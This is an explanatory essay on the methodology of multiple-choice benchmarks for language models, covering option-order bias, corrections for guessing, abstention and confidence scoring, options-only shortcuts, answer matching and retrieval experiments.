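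Other ways of marking free text make different mistakes. Counting the words that a reply shares with the correct answer can give a high mark to a reply that reverses the meaning by adding "not". A second language model can mark the replies, but this takes more computation and tends to give longer replies higher marks. Aguirre and colleagues propose A-VERT, which needs less computation. A small model converts the reply, along with several phrasings of the correct and wrong answers, into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The reply counts as correct if its list is closest to that of a phrasing of the correct answer. This method agreed with human markers 96% of the time. The 4% disagreement is larger than the gap between many leading models' scores, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

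### Moving the options

A model that understands a question should choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* reports that reordering the options changed the performance of language models by up to 75% on some benchmarks. The size of the effect depends on which orders are compared. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers and picks the first option on the rest scores 100% if the correct option always comes first, 60% if it never does, and 70% if it is spread evenly over four positions.

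Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the contents of MMLU's options and found that every model they tested did worse. The original order must have had some advantage, because if the models simply preferred one position, shuffling would help some and hurt others. The models may have seen the questions in that order during training. Shuffling also damages some questions, because an option such as "both A and B" no longer refers to the right answers.

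An option's position and its label can each influence a model's choice. To separate the two, a tester can leave the options in place and reverse the letters, so that the first line is D and the last is A. If a model that picked the first line before the change still picks it, the model prefers that position. If it now picks the last line, it prefers the letter A. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, study label bias and ways to reduce it. *The Order Effect* (2025) treats both biases as part of a wider problem, in which language models often change their output when someone reorders parts of a prompt without changing its meaning. It credits the early work on multiple-choice questions to Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in 2023, and Zheng and colleagues soon after.

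The usual remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average the probability of each option's content. Suppose that a question has only two options, iron and magma, and that the model leans toward A. The probabilities are again invented:

| Order | Probability of iron | Probability of magma | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. iron, B. magma | 0.70 | 0.30 | Iron |
| A. magma, B. iron | 0.45 | 0.55 | Magma |
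| Average | 0.575 | 0.425 | Iron |

If a model answers a question with its options in every possible order, its lean toward A affects each option equally and cancels out. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the ten in MMLU-Pro have more than 3.6 million, so testers can rotate the list instead. Ten rotations put every option in every position once, but some effects of order remain because each option keeps almost the same neighbors. Rotation also takes a lot of computation with reasoning models, which have to write a full answer for every order. The tester then takes the most common choice.

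### Measuring consistency directly

Some newer tests measure a model's inconsistency, which averaging hides. One of them, AA-Symmetry (Artificial Analysis, 2026), has 120 base questions with 440 variations. Some variations reorder the options or swap their labels, and others negate a yes/no question. The test is mainly for decision models, which are built to choose from a fixed list and return a probability for every option in a single step.

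The scoring rule for version 1.1 looks at the option that the model finds most probable. Artificial Analysis gives a question 0 if that option changes between the forms of the question. Otherwise, with K options and a probability p for the chosen one, the program first rescales p so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1:

r = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The question's score is then 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest r across its forms. Suppose a model always picks iron from four options, with a probability of 0.85 in one order and 0.70 in another. Then r is 0.80 in the first order and 0.60 in the second, so the question scores 0.80. If iron falls to second place in even one form, the question scores 0, however small the change in probability. The Symmetry Score is the average over all questions, scaled from 0 to 100.

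The rule doesn't use the answer key, so a model that picks the same wrong option with the same confidence every time gets full marks, as does one that consistently declines to answer. In the first results, Mammoth 27B scored highest, with 96, largely because it often and consistently declined to answer. It kept its choice on 99% of the questions, while Drex Max v1.1 did so on 91%. Clef did so on only 67%, which means that rewording alone changed its answer to a third of the questions.

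Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) gives newer results from December 2026, under version 1.1. Snap 1.3 leads with 92, up from 81 for its predecessor, and Bison 31B has 89. The lead amounts to fewer than four questions out of 120. The same article gives Snap 1.3's consistency as 69% of questions. This figure must use a stricter test than whether the model kept its choice, perhaps also requiring its confidence to stay the same. Every changed choice scores 0, so a model that kept its choice on only 69% of the questions could score at most 69.

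## What does an accuracy figure mean once guessing and confidence are counted?

Even when a program reads every choice correctly, some of the right answers are lucky guesses. The usual correction for luck rearranges the equation applied earlier to Gemma-3-12B. For an accuracy A on questions with k options, the share of answers known is

K = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

This is how the GPQA non-experts' 34% became 12%. On a ten-option test, the same 34% would correspond to knowing about 27%.

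Examiners can get the same number by negative marking, which SALTISE (2019), in a guide to multiple-choice tests, calls the "rights minus wrongs" model. On a test with k options per question, a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points. A test-taker with 34 right and 66 wrong answers on a four-option test scores 34 − 66/3 = 12 points out of 100. Blind guessing on such a test earns nothing on average, because a guesser gets about three wrong answers for every right one, and the three penalties of a third of a point cancel the point gained.

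Both methods assume that people who don't know an answer guess blindly, which is false whenever someone can rule out an option. On a test made up of questions like the mineral one, a solver who rules out two options and guesses between the others would score 50% on average, or 33% after correction, without knowing any of the answers. A model that eliminates seven of ten options and guesses among the other three gets a corrected score of 26%. K is therefore better read as the distance from chance than as the share of answers known. It can even be negative: the search solver's 20.26% on ARC's Challenge Set becomes −6%, because it chose distractors more often than blind guessing would have.

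Clark and colleagues gave partial credit for ties on ARC: a system may report a tie between k options, and it earns 1/k of a point if the correct answer is among them. A system that narrows the mineral question to luster and hardness gets half a point, which is what it would average by guessing between the two. The two programs that defined the Challenge Set scored 1.02% and 2.03% on its test questions, instead of zero, because they occasionally reported ties that included the correct answer.

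### How much of a score is down to the choice of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For n questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n).

A model that scores 90% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Correcting for chance lowers the score to 87% and widens the margin to nearly 6 points. The normal approximation used for these margins is unreliable near 100%. It gives a perfect score a margin of zero, although a model that really misses 1.5% of such questions would still get all 198 right about 5% of the time.

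Some leaderboards use these margins to rank models. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), seven models with scores from 6.58% to 8.61%, each with a margin of about one point, shared fourth place in April 2025.

When two models answer the same questions, comparing their separate margins is too cautious, because both score higher on an easy set and lower on a hard one. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. For example, if one model gets 184 Diamond questions right and another gets 178, the first leads by 3 points. If the two samples were unrelated, the margin on that lead would be 5.5 points. If the first model alone was right on 10 questions and the second alone on 4, the margin is only 3.7 points, which is still larger than the lead.

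None of these margins covers wrong answer keys or the effect of reordering the options, which add uncertainty of their own.

### Three options or ten

MMLU-Pro's ten options lower the chance level to about 10%, but research on educational testing mostly recommends fewer options. Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis covered 80 years of studies. According to the summary in Rodriguez (2014), its 27 articles showed that going from four or five options to three made little or no difference, on average, to how hard questions were, how well they separated strong students from weak ones, or how reliable the scores were. Students can also answer more three-option questions in the same time, so the exam can cover more of the subject.

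Three options are enough largely because writers run out of good distractors, and an option that nobody finds plausible does not make guessing any harder. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes Rodriguez's view that "in most cases, only three are feasible". *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* found that questions in three testing programs seldom had more than three useful options.

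*More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) compared two semesters of a psychology course and found that students did better with three options than with four, even after correction for chance. The two semesters had different students, though, and the second group may have been stronger.

The argument from testing time does not apply to language models, which can read ten options with little extra computation. Good questions are scarcer than testing time, at least at expert level, so it makes sense to get more information from each one. But MMLU-Pro also replaced many easy questions with harder ones, so the extra options can't be the only reason it separates models better than MMLU.

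A ten-option question with seven implausible distractors is effectively a three-option question, so a correction for chance that assumes ten options will count some lucky guesses as knowledge. Balepur and colleagues found such distractors in MMLU-Pro. They had GPT-5 check benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use, such as having plausible distractors and exactly one right answer. Removing the questions that broke the rules changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. GPT-5 agreed only moderately with human annotators on these rules (Cohen's κ of 0.50, where 1 is perfect), so its verdict on any single question is unreliable.

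### Taking the difficulty of questions into account

Accuracy gives every question the same weight, although an easy question can't separate two strong models. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. A common version gives the probability of a right answer as

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

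Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The number a sets how sharply the question separates test-takers just below that difficulty from those just above it, and g is the guessing floor, usually close to 1/k. With g = 0.25 and a = 1.5, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. A model three units weaker is right 26% of the time, just above the floor, and a model two units stronger is right 96% of the time. The floor can be higher than 1/k for a question with weak distractors.

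Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, applied a version without a guessing floor to 29 models' answers to the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The questions have between 2 and 21 options. All 29 models got the same 85 questions wrong. Even if every question had ten options, blind guessing would leave only about 24 that all 29 missed. Either the models were drawn to the same distractors or some of the answer keys are wrong. Sharma and colleagues reasonably excluded these 85 questions, since a question that every model misses doesn't help rank them.

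On the remaining 428 questions, the exam measured ability most precisely for middling models and much less precisely for the strongest. A question gives the most information about a model that has about an even chance of answering it correctly, and few questions were at that level for the strongest models. Each question's difficulty, and how well it separates stronger from weaker models, were estimated from only 29 answers, so the individual estimates are rough.

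Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the exam measures one general ability instead of separate skills in eight subjects. Their main statistic for this, 0.998 out of 1, is weak evidence because they calculate it from a model that already assumes a single ability, and because the formula approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. The correlations between the models' ability in a subject and their overall ability are stronger evidence, at 0.81 to 0.87 in the four subjects with at least 50 questions.

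### Should "I don't know" earn anything?

Accuracy scores a blank and a wrong answer both as zero, so a model gets its highest expected score by answering every question, however unsure it is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence, since developers choose and tune models by their scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

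Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and put it in the prompt, together with the marking scheme. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Traditional negative marking is the special case t = 1/k. It removes the gain from blind guessing, but a student who can rule out even one option should still guess. Several exams have used penalties of this kind, among them India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

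*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without options. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer interested only in accuracy would reject it. But with a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

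In the same test, the models abstained more when the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. They raised the penalty as high as 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, and the models still answered almost everything. Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, by comparing each model's stated confidence with the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam this improved GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude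 that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it. This seems only partly right for Humanity's Last Exam, where the models' stated confidence was far too high and all ten listed models stayed below zero even after the correction.

A prompt's wording can affect how often a model abstains more than the confidence threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions with a threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing the risk of being wrong. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence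 to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models do abstain according to their confidence. Both findings can be true, since a model can abstain more often when it is less sure and still ignore the threshold in the prompt.

There is also a case for not penalizing wrong answers. A penalized score depends on a model's willingness to take risks as well as its knowledge, whereas a test that requires every model to answer every question measures knowledge on equal terms. Requiring answers also reveals partial knowledge that abstaining would hide. These are good reasons to use accuracy for comparing knowledge, but they don't answer the objection that developers tune their models to whatever the leaderboards count. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

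### The Decision Score

Testers can avoid the problem of whether a model follows a threshold by collecting its probabilities and applying the thresholds themselves. Artificial Analysis does this in its 2026 Decision Index. One part of the index, HLE-MultiChoice, consists of the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with an added option to decline. If p is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Decision Score for a question is

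50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

At p = 0.9, a right answer scores 50 × (2 − 0.01) = 99.5 and a wrong one scores 50 × (1 − 0.81) = 9.5. Any probability the model puts on "I don't know" lowers p. The table shows a model's expected score on a four-option question when it has no information about which option is right.

| What the model does | p | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
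| Declines completely | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Guesses and spreads its probability evenly | 0.25 | 71.9 | 46.9 | 53.1 |
| Guesses and puts 90% on its choice | 0.9 | 99.5 | 9.5 | 32.0 |

A score in the low 50s therefore indicates almost no knowledge, although it looks like a mark for getting half the questions right.

The formula comes from averaging the score over every possible threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a marking scheme equivalent to the one proposed by Kalai and colleagues. At threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and abstaining earns 0. A model with confidence p answers at every threshold below p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns p − p²/2 if right and loses p²/2 if wrong. Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives the Decision Score. For p = 0.9, the averages are 0.495 and −0.405, so the Decision Score is 99.5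 for a right answer and 9.5 for a wrong one.

A model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is q and the model reports p, it can expect

50 × (1 + q² − (p − q)²),

which is highest when p equals q. *BAS* (2026) proposes a score with the same property, but it uses the penalty t/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. Averaged evenly over thresholds, that penalty makes a single wrong answer given with complete certainty infinitely costly. The Decision Score never falls below 0, so one such mistake can't ruin a model's result. The price is that it gives every threshold equal weight, and a hospital that needs 99% certainty may care little about how a model does at 20%.

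Two models with the same accuracy can get different Decision Scores. A model that answers half the questions correctly with 100% confidence and guesses among four options on the rest, giving each guess a probability of 25%, has an accuracy of 62.5% and a Decision Score of about 77. Another model with the same accuracy that assigns 95% probability to every answer scores 64.

Overconfidence of this kind is common on Humanity's Last Exam. Over a whole test, the Decision Score is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score), where the Brier score is the average of (p − c)². Wang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash had a Brier score of 0.485 and an average stated confidence of 89%, about 50 points above its accuracy. That implies an accuracy of roughly 39% and a Decision Score of about 45, less than the 50 it would get for declining every question. This estimate includes the exam's free-answer questions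 and uses the confidence the model stated in words, so its score on HLE-MultiChoice could be quite different.

Artificial Analysis has made a smaller change to its main Intelligence Index. It now scores 3,000 factual questions partly on accuracy (10% of the index) and partly on how rarely the model gives false answers (5%). HLE-Diamond counts for another 10%, and its scoring still doesn't penalize guessing.

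## Can a model find the answer from the options alone?

Answer options may contain cues to the correct answer even without the question. Mihaylov and colleagues checked this for OpenBookQA by training small neural networks on only the options from its 4,957 training questions. One network scored 49.6% on the test questions and another 50.2%, against a chance level of 25%. Either score is about what a model would get by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest.

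### How the two OpenBookQA solvers work

The network that scored 49.6% is called the plausible answer detector. It converts the words of each option separately into a list of numbers, then uses weights learned in training to turn that list into a score for how much the option resembles a correct answer to some science question. The solver picks the option with the highest score. This works because the crowd workers had to invent three wrong answers for every question, and some of those are absurd. Mihaylov and colleagues give "a magical place" and "flying cats" as examples of options that are very unlikely to be right. In the question about the moon's surface, one wrong option is that it contains a core of cheese. The rule against words like "not" and "except" made such options easier to dismiss, because an absurd option could only be correct in a negated question.

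The odd-one-out solver, which scored 50.2%, computes a learned measure of similarity between each option and each of the other three, adds up the three values, and picks the option with the lowest total. Workers usually started with the correct answer and then thought up the wrong ones, which tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the correct answer. In the question about which object lets the most heat through, the wrong options are a pair of jeans, a cotton hat and cotton candy. A solver could choose the steel spoon because it is the only hard object, without knowing that the question is about heat.

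A third network, which compared the stem with each option, also scored 50.2%, so these networks gained nothing from reading the stem. Every network trained without outside facts correctly answered the same 34.4% of the development questions, a far larger overlap than if their successes were unrelated. These questions were apparently easy for any model that had learned how the workers wrote.

### Language models without the question

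*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether general language models could answer from the options alone without training on a benchmark. Four open models were each given between 5 and 25 worked examples with the stems left out, followed by the options of a new question. The benchmarks were ARC's Challenge Set, MMLU and HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the best ending for a short passage. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the best result, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

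One possible explanation is that the models had memorized the answer letters. To test this, Balepur and colleagues gave them the real stem with four identical options, all the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could beat chance. They also tried blank options and no options at all. The models beat the baseline only once in these tests, by a small margin, so they probably had not memorized the letters. They could still have memorized the text of the answers, which would help them choose among real options but not in these tests.

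A single option may also contain cues, such as a suspicious "always". To test this, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of an ending may give it away.

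The models might also infer the original question from the options. The researchers had them write a question to fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as when the models answered from the options directly. The researchers then read the questions LLaMA-2 invented for ARC. In 43 cases the invented question was answerable and led the model to the correct option, and 42% of these questions had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions that led to a wrong option did.

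When the researchers trained T5, a smaller model, on the options alone, it stayed near chance on ARC but reached 72.1% on HellaSwag. LLaMA-2 therefore probably used general knowledge to choose ARC answers, whereas HellaSwag has cues that a model can learn with little knowledge.

### Training a model to exploit the options

A model that is only prompted may miss cues that it could learn to use through training. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had any. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

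| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | After correction for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce HellaSwag's flaws. Models prompted with the options alone did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better on GoldenSwag. TruthfulQA originally had four options, and choosing the odd one out was often enough to find the answer. Its developers cut the options to two to fix this, but the trained model still picked the right one 83% of the time.

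The model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more options per question, probably because GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the added distractors. In one biology question, the key lists six parts of a cell and is much longer than any other option. A chemistry question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The key is "0" and the other nine options all end in "J/K", so the missing unit reveals the answer. Gemma-3 27B got this question wrong even with the stem. It calculated the entropy gained by the gas, 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, overlooking the surroundings, which lose as much entropy as the gas gains.

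These figures show how much information the options contain, though a better classifier might extract more. They do not show how much an ordinary model relies on such cues. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and models don't normally train on half of the benchmark.

### What a model does when it has the question

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", each correct for one question. A model that looks only at the options makes the same choice both times, so it gets one of the two right and scores 50%.

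The pairs come from 7,611 questions in six benchmarks, including ARC, OpenBookQA and QASC. A program linked two questions whenever the correct answer to each meant the same as a wrong option for the other, which ensured that both options were plausible. It then chose the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice, giving 820 questions.

If some models ranked high because they answered from the options alone, they should rank lower on this set of pairs. Balepur and Rudinger used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of 12 models on the original questions and on this set. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, so only about three or four of the 66 model pairs changed order.

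This is good evidence that the models weren't ignoring the questions and that the rankings did not depend on shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that shortcuts didn't affect the scores. Models that ranked higher also tended to do better from the options alone, so shortcuts could have widened the gaps between models without changing their order.

### Working out the missing question

A reasoning model's trace, the steps it writes before its answer, gives some indication of how it chooses. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, 12 models answered 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the stem. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Step-by-step reasoning improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, fewer than when the models had the whole question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer improved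 its accuracy very little.

The researchers read 180 of the ARC traces. Some used shallow cues, as when a model preferred 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated options, looked for patterns, or guessed the question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model reasoned that the examiner was probably asking for a renewable resource and chose trees. When a model guessed the question in its trace and answered correctly, the guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with only 9% and 13% when it answered incorrectly.

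The researchers also checked whether the traces reflect how the models chose. For example, they planted duplicate options, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. They treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right. They can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions, although no guessed question was worded exactly like the original.

Inferring the question from the options, and then the answer, takes knowledge. To choose trees, a model must know which resources are renewable and that examiners like to ask about it. But this is a different skill from answering the question, and a benchmark meant to measure it should do so separately. Models also don't need it in an ordinary test. In the researchers' sample of traces with the stem present, no model guessed at the question, and models usually used shallow cues as a check after solving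 the problem.

This distinction matters when someone uses options-only accuracy to judge a benchmark. BenchMarker, the toolkit for finding flawed questions, counts a question as having a shortcut only if models pick the key without seeing the stem and also fail to guess the original question. By this rule, the share of TruthfulQA questions with a shortcut falls from 83% to 6%. GPT-5, which compares the guessed and original questions, agreed with human annotators 82% of the time (Cohen's κ of 0.61).

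The rule may be too lenient, since a model can guess the question correctly and still choose an option because it is the odd one out. But Balepur and colleagues found no sign that the flagged questions inflate scores. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% both on the flagged questions and on the rest, and removing the flagged questions did not change how the models ranked.

### Writing better options

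The simplest remedy is to follow the rules teachers use. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the stem because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. Under a standard rule, options should be similar in content, so the trace study replaced the engine with a gas stove. Gemini then picked the glass bottle, which is wrong.

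The rules are hard to apply to existing benchmarks because deleting every question that breaks them would leave some benchmarks almost empty. According to BenchMarker's judges, the average HellaSwag question breaks about eight of the 19 rules. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions seem to break at least two, which educators consider unacceptable. Benchmarks built from school exams do much better. These counts are rough because the judges agree only moderately with people.

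Deleting the questions that broke two or more rules also moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Deleting the same number of questions at random moved each model by one place.

Repairing a benchmark can add new flaws. In GoldenSwag, 4% of questions have several correct answers, down from 18% in HellaSwag, but the grammar of the stem and options doesn't match in 79%, up from 68%. In MMLU-Pro, 22% of questions have more than one correct option, compared with 10% in MMLU. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but a language model had added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Balepur and colleagues also asked three strong models to fix the faults that BenchMarker had found in TruthfulQA. The share of questions with two or more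 errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but well over half of the questions gained a new error.

### Removing the options

Without options there is nothing to exploit, but many questions stop making sense. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, converted ARC into ARC-DA, in which the model has to write its own answer:

1. A program removed about half of the 7,787 questions because they contained phrases such as "which of" or "best", which usually refer to the options.
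2. Five crowd workers answered each remaining question without seeing the options. The question survived if at least two of them gave an answer and some of their answers shared a word.
3. In-house reviewers dropped questions that were still too open, such as "Name an insect", corrected the list of accepted answers, and reworded incomplete stems.

ARC-DA kept 2,985 questions, or 38% of the original set, with an average of 2.8 accepted answers each. It dropped "What best describes skin?", whose key was "flexible", because the question was too vague. Some questions became easier. In one question about what many animals depend on plants for, the original key was "shelter", but ARC-DA also accepts "food", which was not among the original options.

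Marking the answers became harder. The best system, a language model with retrieved text, scored 81% on the test questions when crowd workers rated its answers, but 61.4% by word overlap with the accepted answers. The two measures usually ranked systems in a similar order, but crowd workers gave two other systems 75% each, while their word-overlap scores differed by four points. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from small differences in automatic scores.

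The drop in accuracy can be much larger when nobody filters the questions for vagueness. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 current models on medical exam questions and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, mark the free-text answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and the two models specialized in medicine lost the most. Some of the loss probably comes from questions that are ambiguous without their options. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, but they were about as accurate on the rest, so their scores did not depend on the questions they could guess or remember.

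### Checking free answers against the key

Chandak and colleagues recommend a method they call answer matching. The model under test sees only the stem and writes an answer. A second model then receives the stem, the answer and the key, and decides whether the answer matches the key. It doesn't need to be able to solve the question. The answer must contain everything in the key but may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". A numerical answer must be within 1% of the key.

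To measure how well a grading method works, the researchers used Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Simple agreement would be misleading, because a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time if the model is right 70% of the time. The first test used MATH, a set of math problems whose answers a program can check reliably. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and each method judged which ones the model could solve.

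| Grading method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 marks the free answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the free answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the key | 0.98 |

Of the disagreement with the multiple-choice results, 85% came from questions that the model answered correctly with the options but not without them. This shows that choosing an answer is easier than producing one, but not that the model used a shortcut. It could have estimated a value and picked the nearest option, or tested each option in the problem.

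For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two of the researchers marked about 800 free-form answers per benchmark by hand. Recent models that compared answers with the key, even one as small as Qwen3-4B, agreed with the two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. Models that marked answers without the key did worse, and over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

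Removing the options changed the ranking of 17 models. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on another model's reasoning fell considerably, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune these commercial models for chat, where users don't supply options. This doesn't necessarily contradict the stable rankings that Balepur and Rudinger found, because their paired questions still had options, which let a model recognize the right answer or eliminate the wrong one. Answer matching removes this legitimate help along with the shortcuts, so we can't tell from the new ranking which of them had raised a model's earlier rank.

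Without the options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best of these 2025 models scored about 60%. Removing the options may therefore let a benchmark distinguish between leading models even after their multiple-choice scores have saturated, although the drop is probably smaller for today's leaders.

The method costs no more to run than multiple choice, because models write shorter answers when they have no options to go through, and the saving roughly covers the cost of the second model. The larger drawback is that many questions don't work without options. Only 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions were specific enough and had a single correct answer. MMLU-Pro lost more than half of its questions, mostly in subjects such as law, psychology and history, so the remaining questions are largely about science and mathematics.

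The researchers did not test whether a model could fool the grader, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Until someone does, they suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only on answer matching.

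## How much do retrieved documents add to what the model already knows?

Removing the options shows how much they were helping the model. To find out how much documents help, researchers run the same model on the same questions and change only the text in front of each question. A full experiment has up to five conditions:

| Condition | What the model sees | What a comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
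| Closed-book | The question and options | The starting point, which combines stored knowledge, inference and luck |
| Retrieval-augmented | The same, plus documents that a search system found | Against closed-book: the net effect of searching |
| Oracle | The same, plus text known to contain the needed facts | Against closed-book: the room for improvement. Against retrieval-augmented: what is lost because the search is imperfect |
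| Irrelevant documents | The same, plus text on other subjects | Against closed-book: the cost of clutter |
| Contradictory documents | The same, plus text that supports a wrong option | Against closed-book: how easily the model gives up a right answer |

Suppose that a model answers 200 four-option questions. It gets 120 right closed-book (60%), 130 with retrieved documents (65%) and 150 with oracle evidence (75%). Retrieval has added ten right answers, but this is a net figure. The full count might be:

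| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 108 | 12 |
| Wrong closed-book | 22 | 58 |

With search, the model gained 22 right answers and lost 12. If it had searched only when searching helped, it would have scored 142 out of 200, or 71%.

Some of these 34 changes may have nothing to do with the content of the documents. After the usual correction for guessing, a model that scores 60% answers about 93 questions from knowledge and guesses on the other 107. If any extra text makes it guess again, about 20 lucky guesses turn wrong and about 20 unlucky ones turn right. A right answer that turns wrong is therefore weak evidence that a document misled the model. Testing the model with irrelevant documents of the same length shows how many answers change for this reason. The net gain of 5 points is also uncertain, with a margin of error of 5.7 points based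 on the 34 changed answers.

### The share of the possible gain

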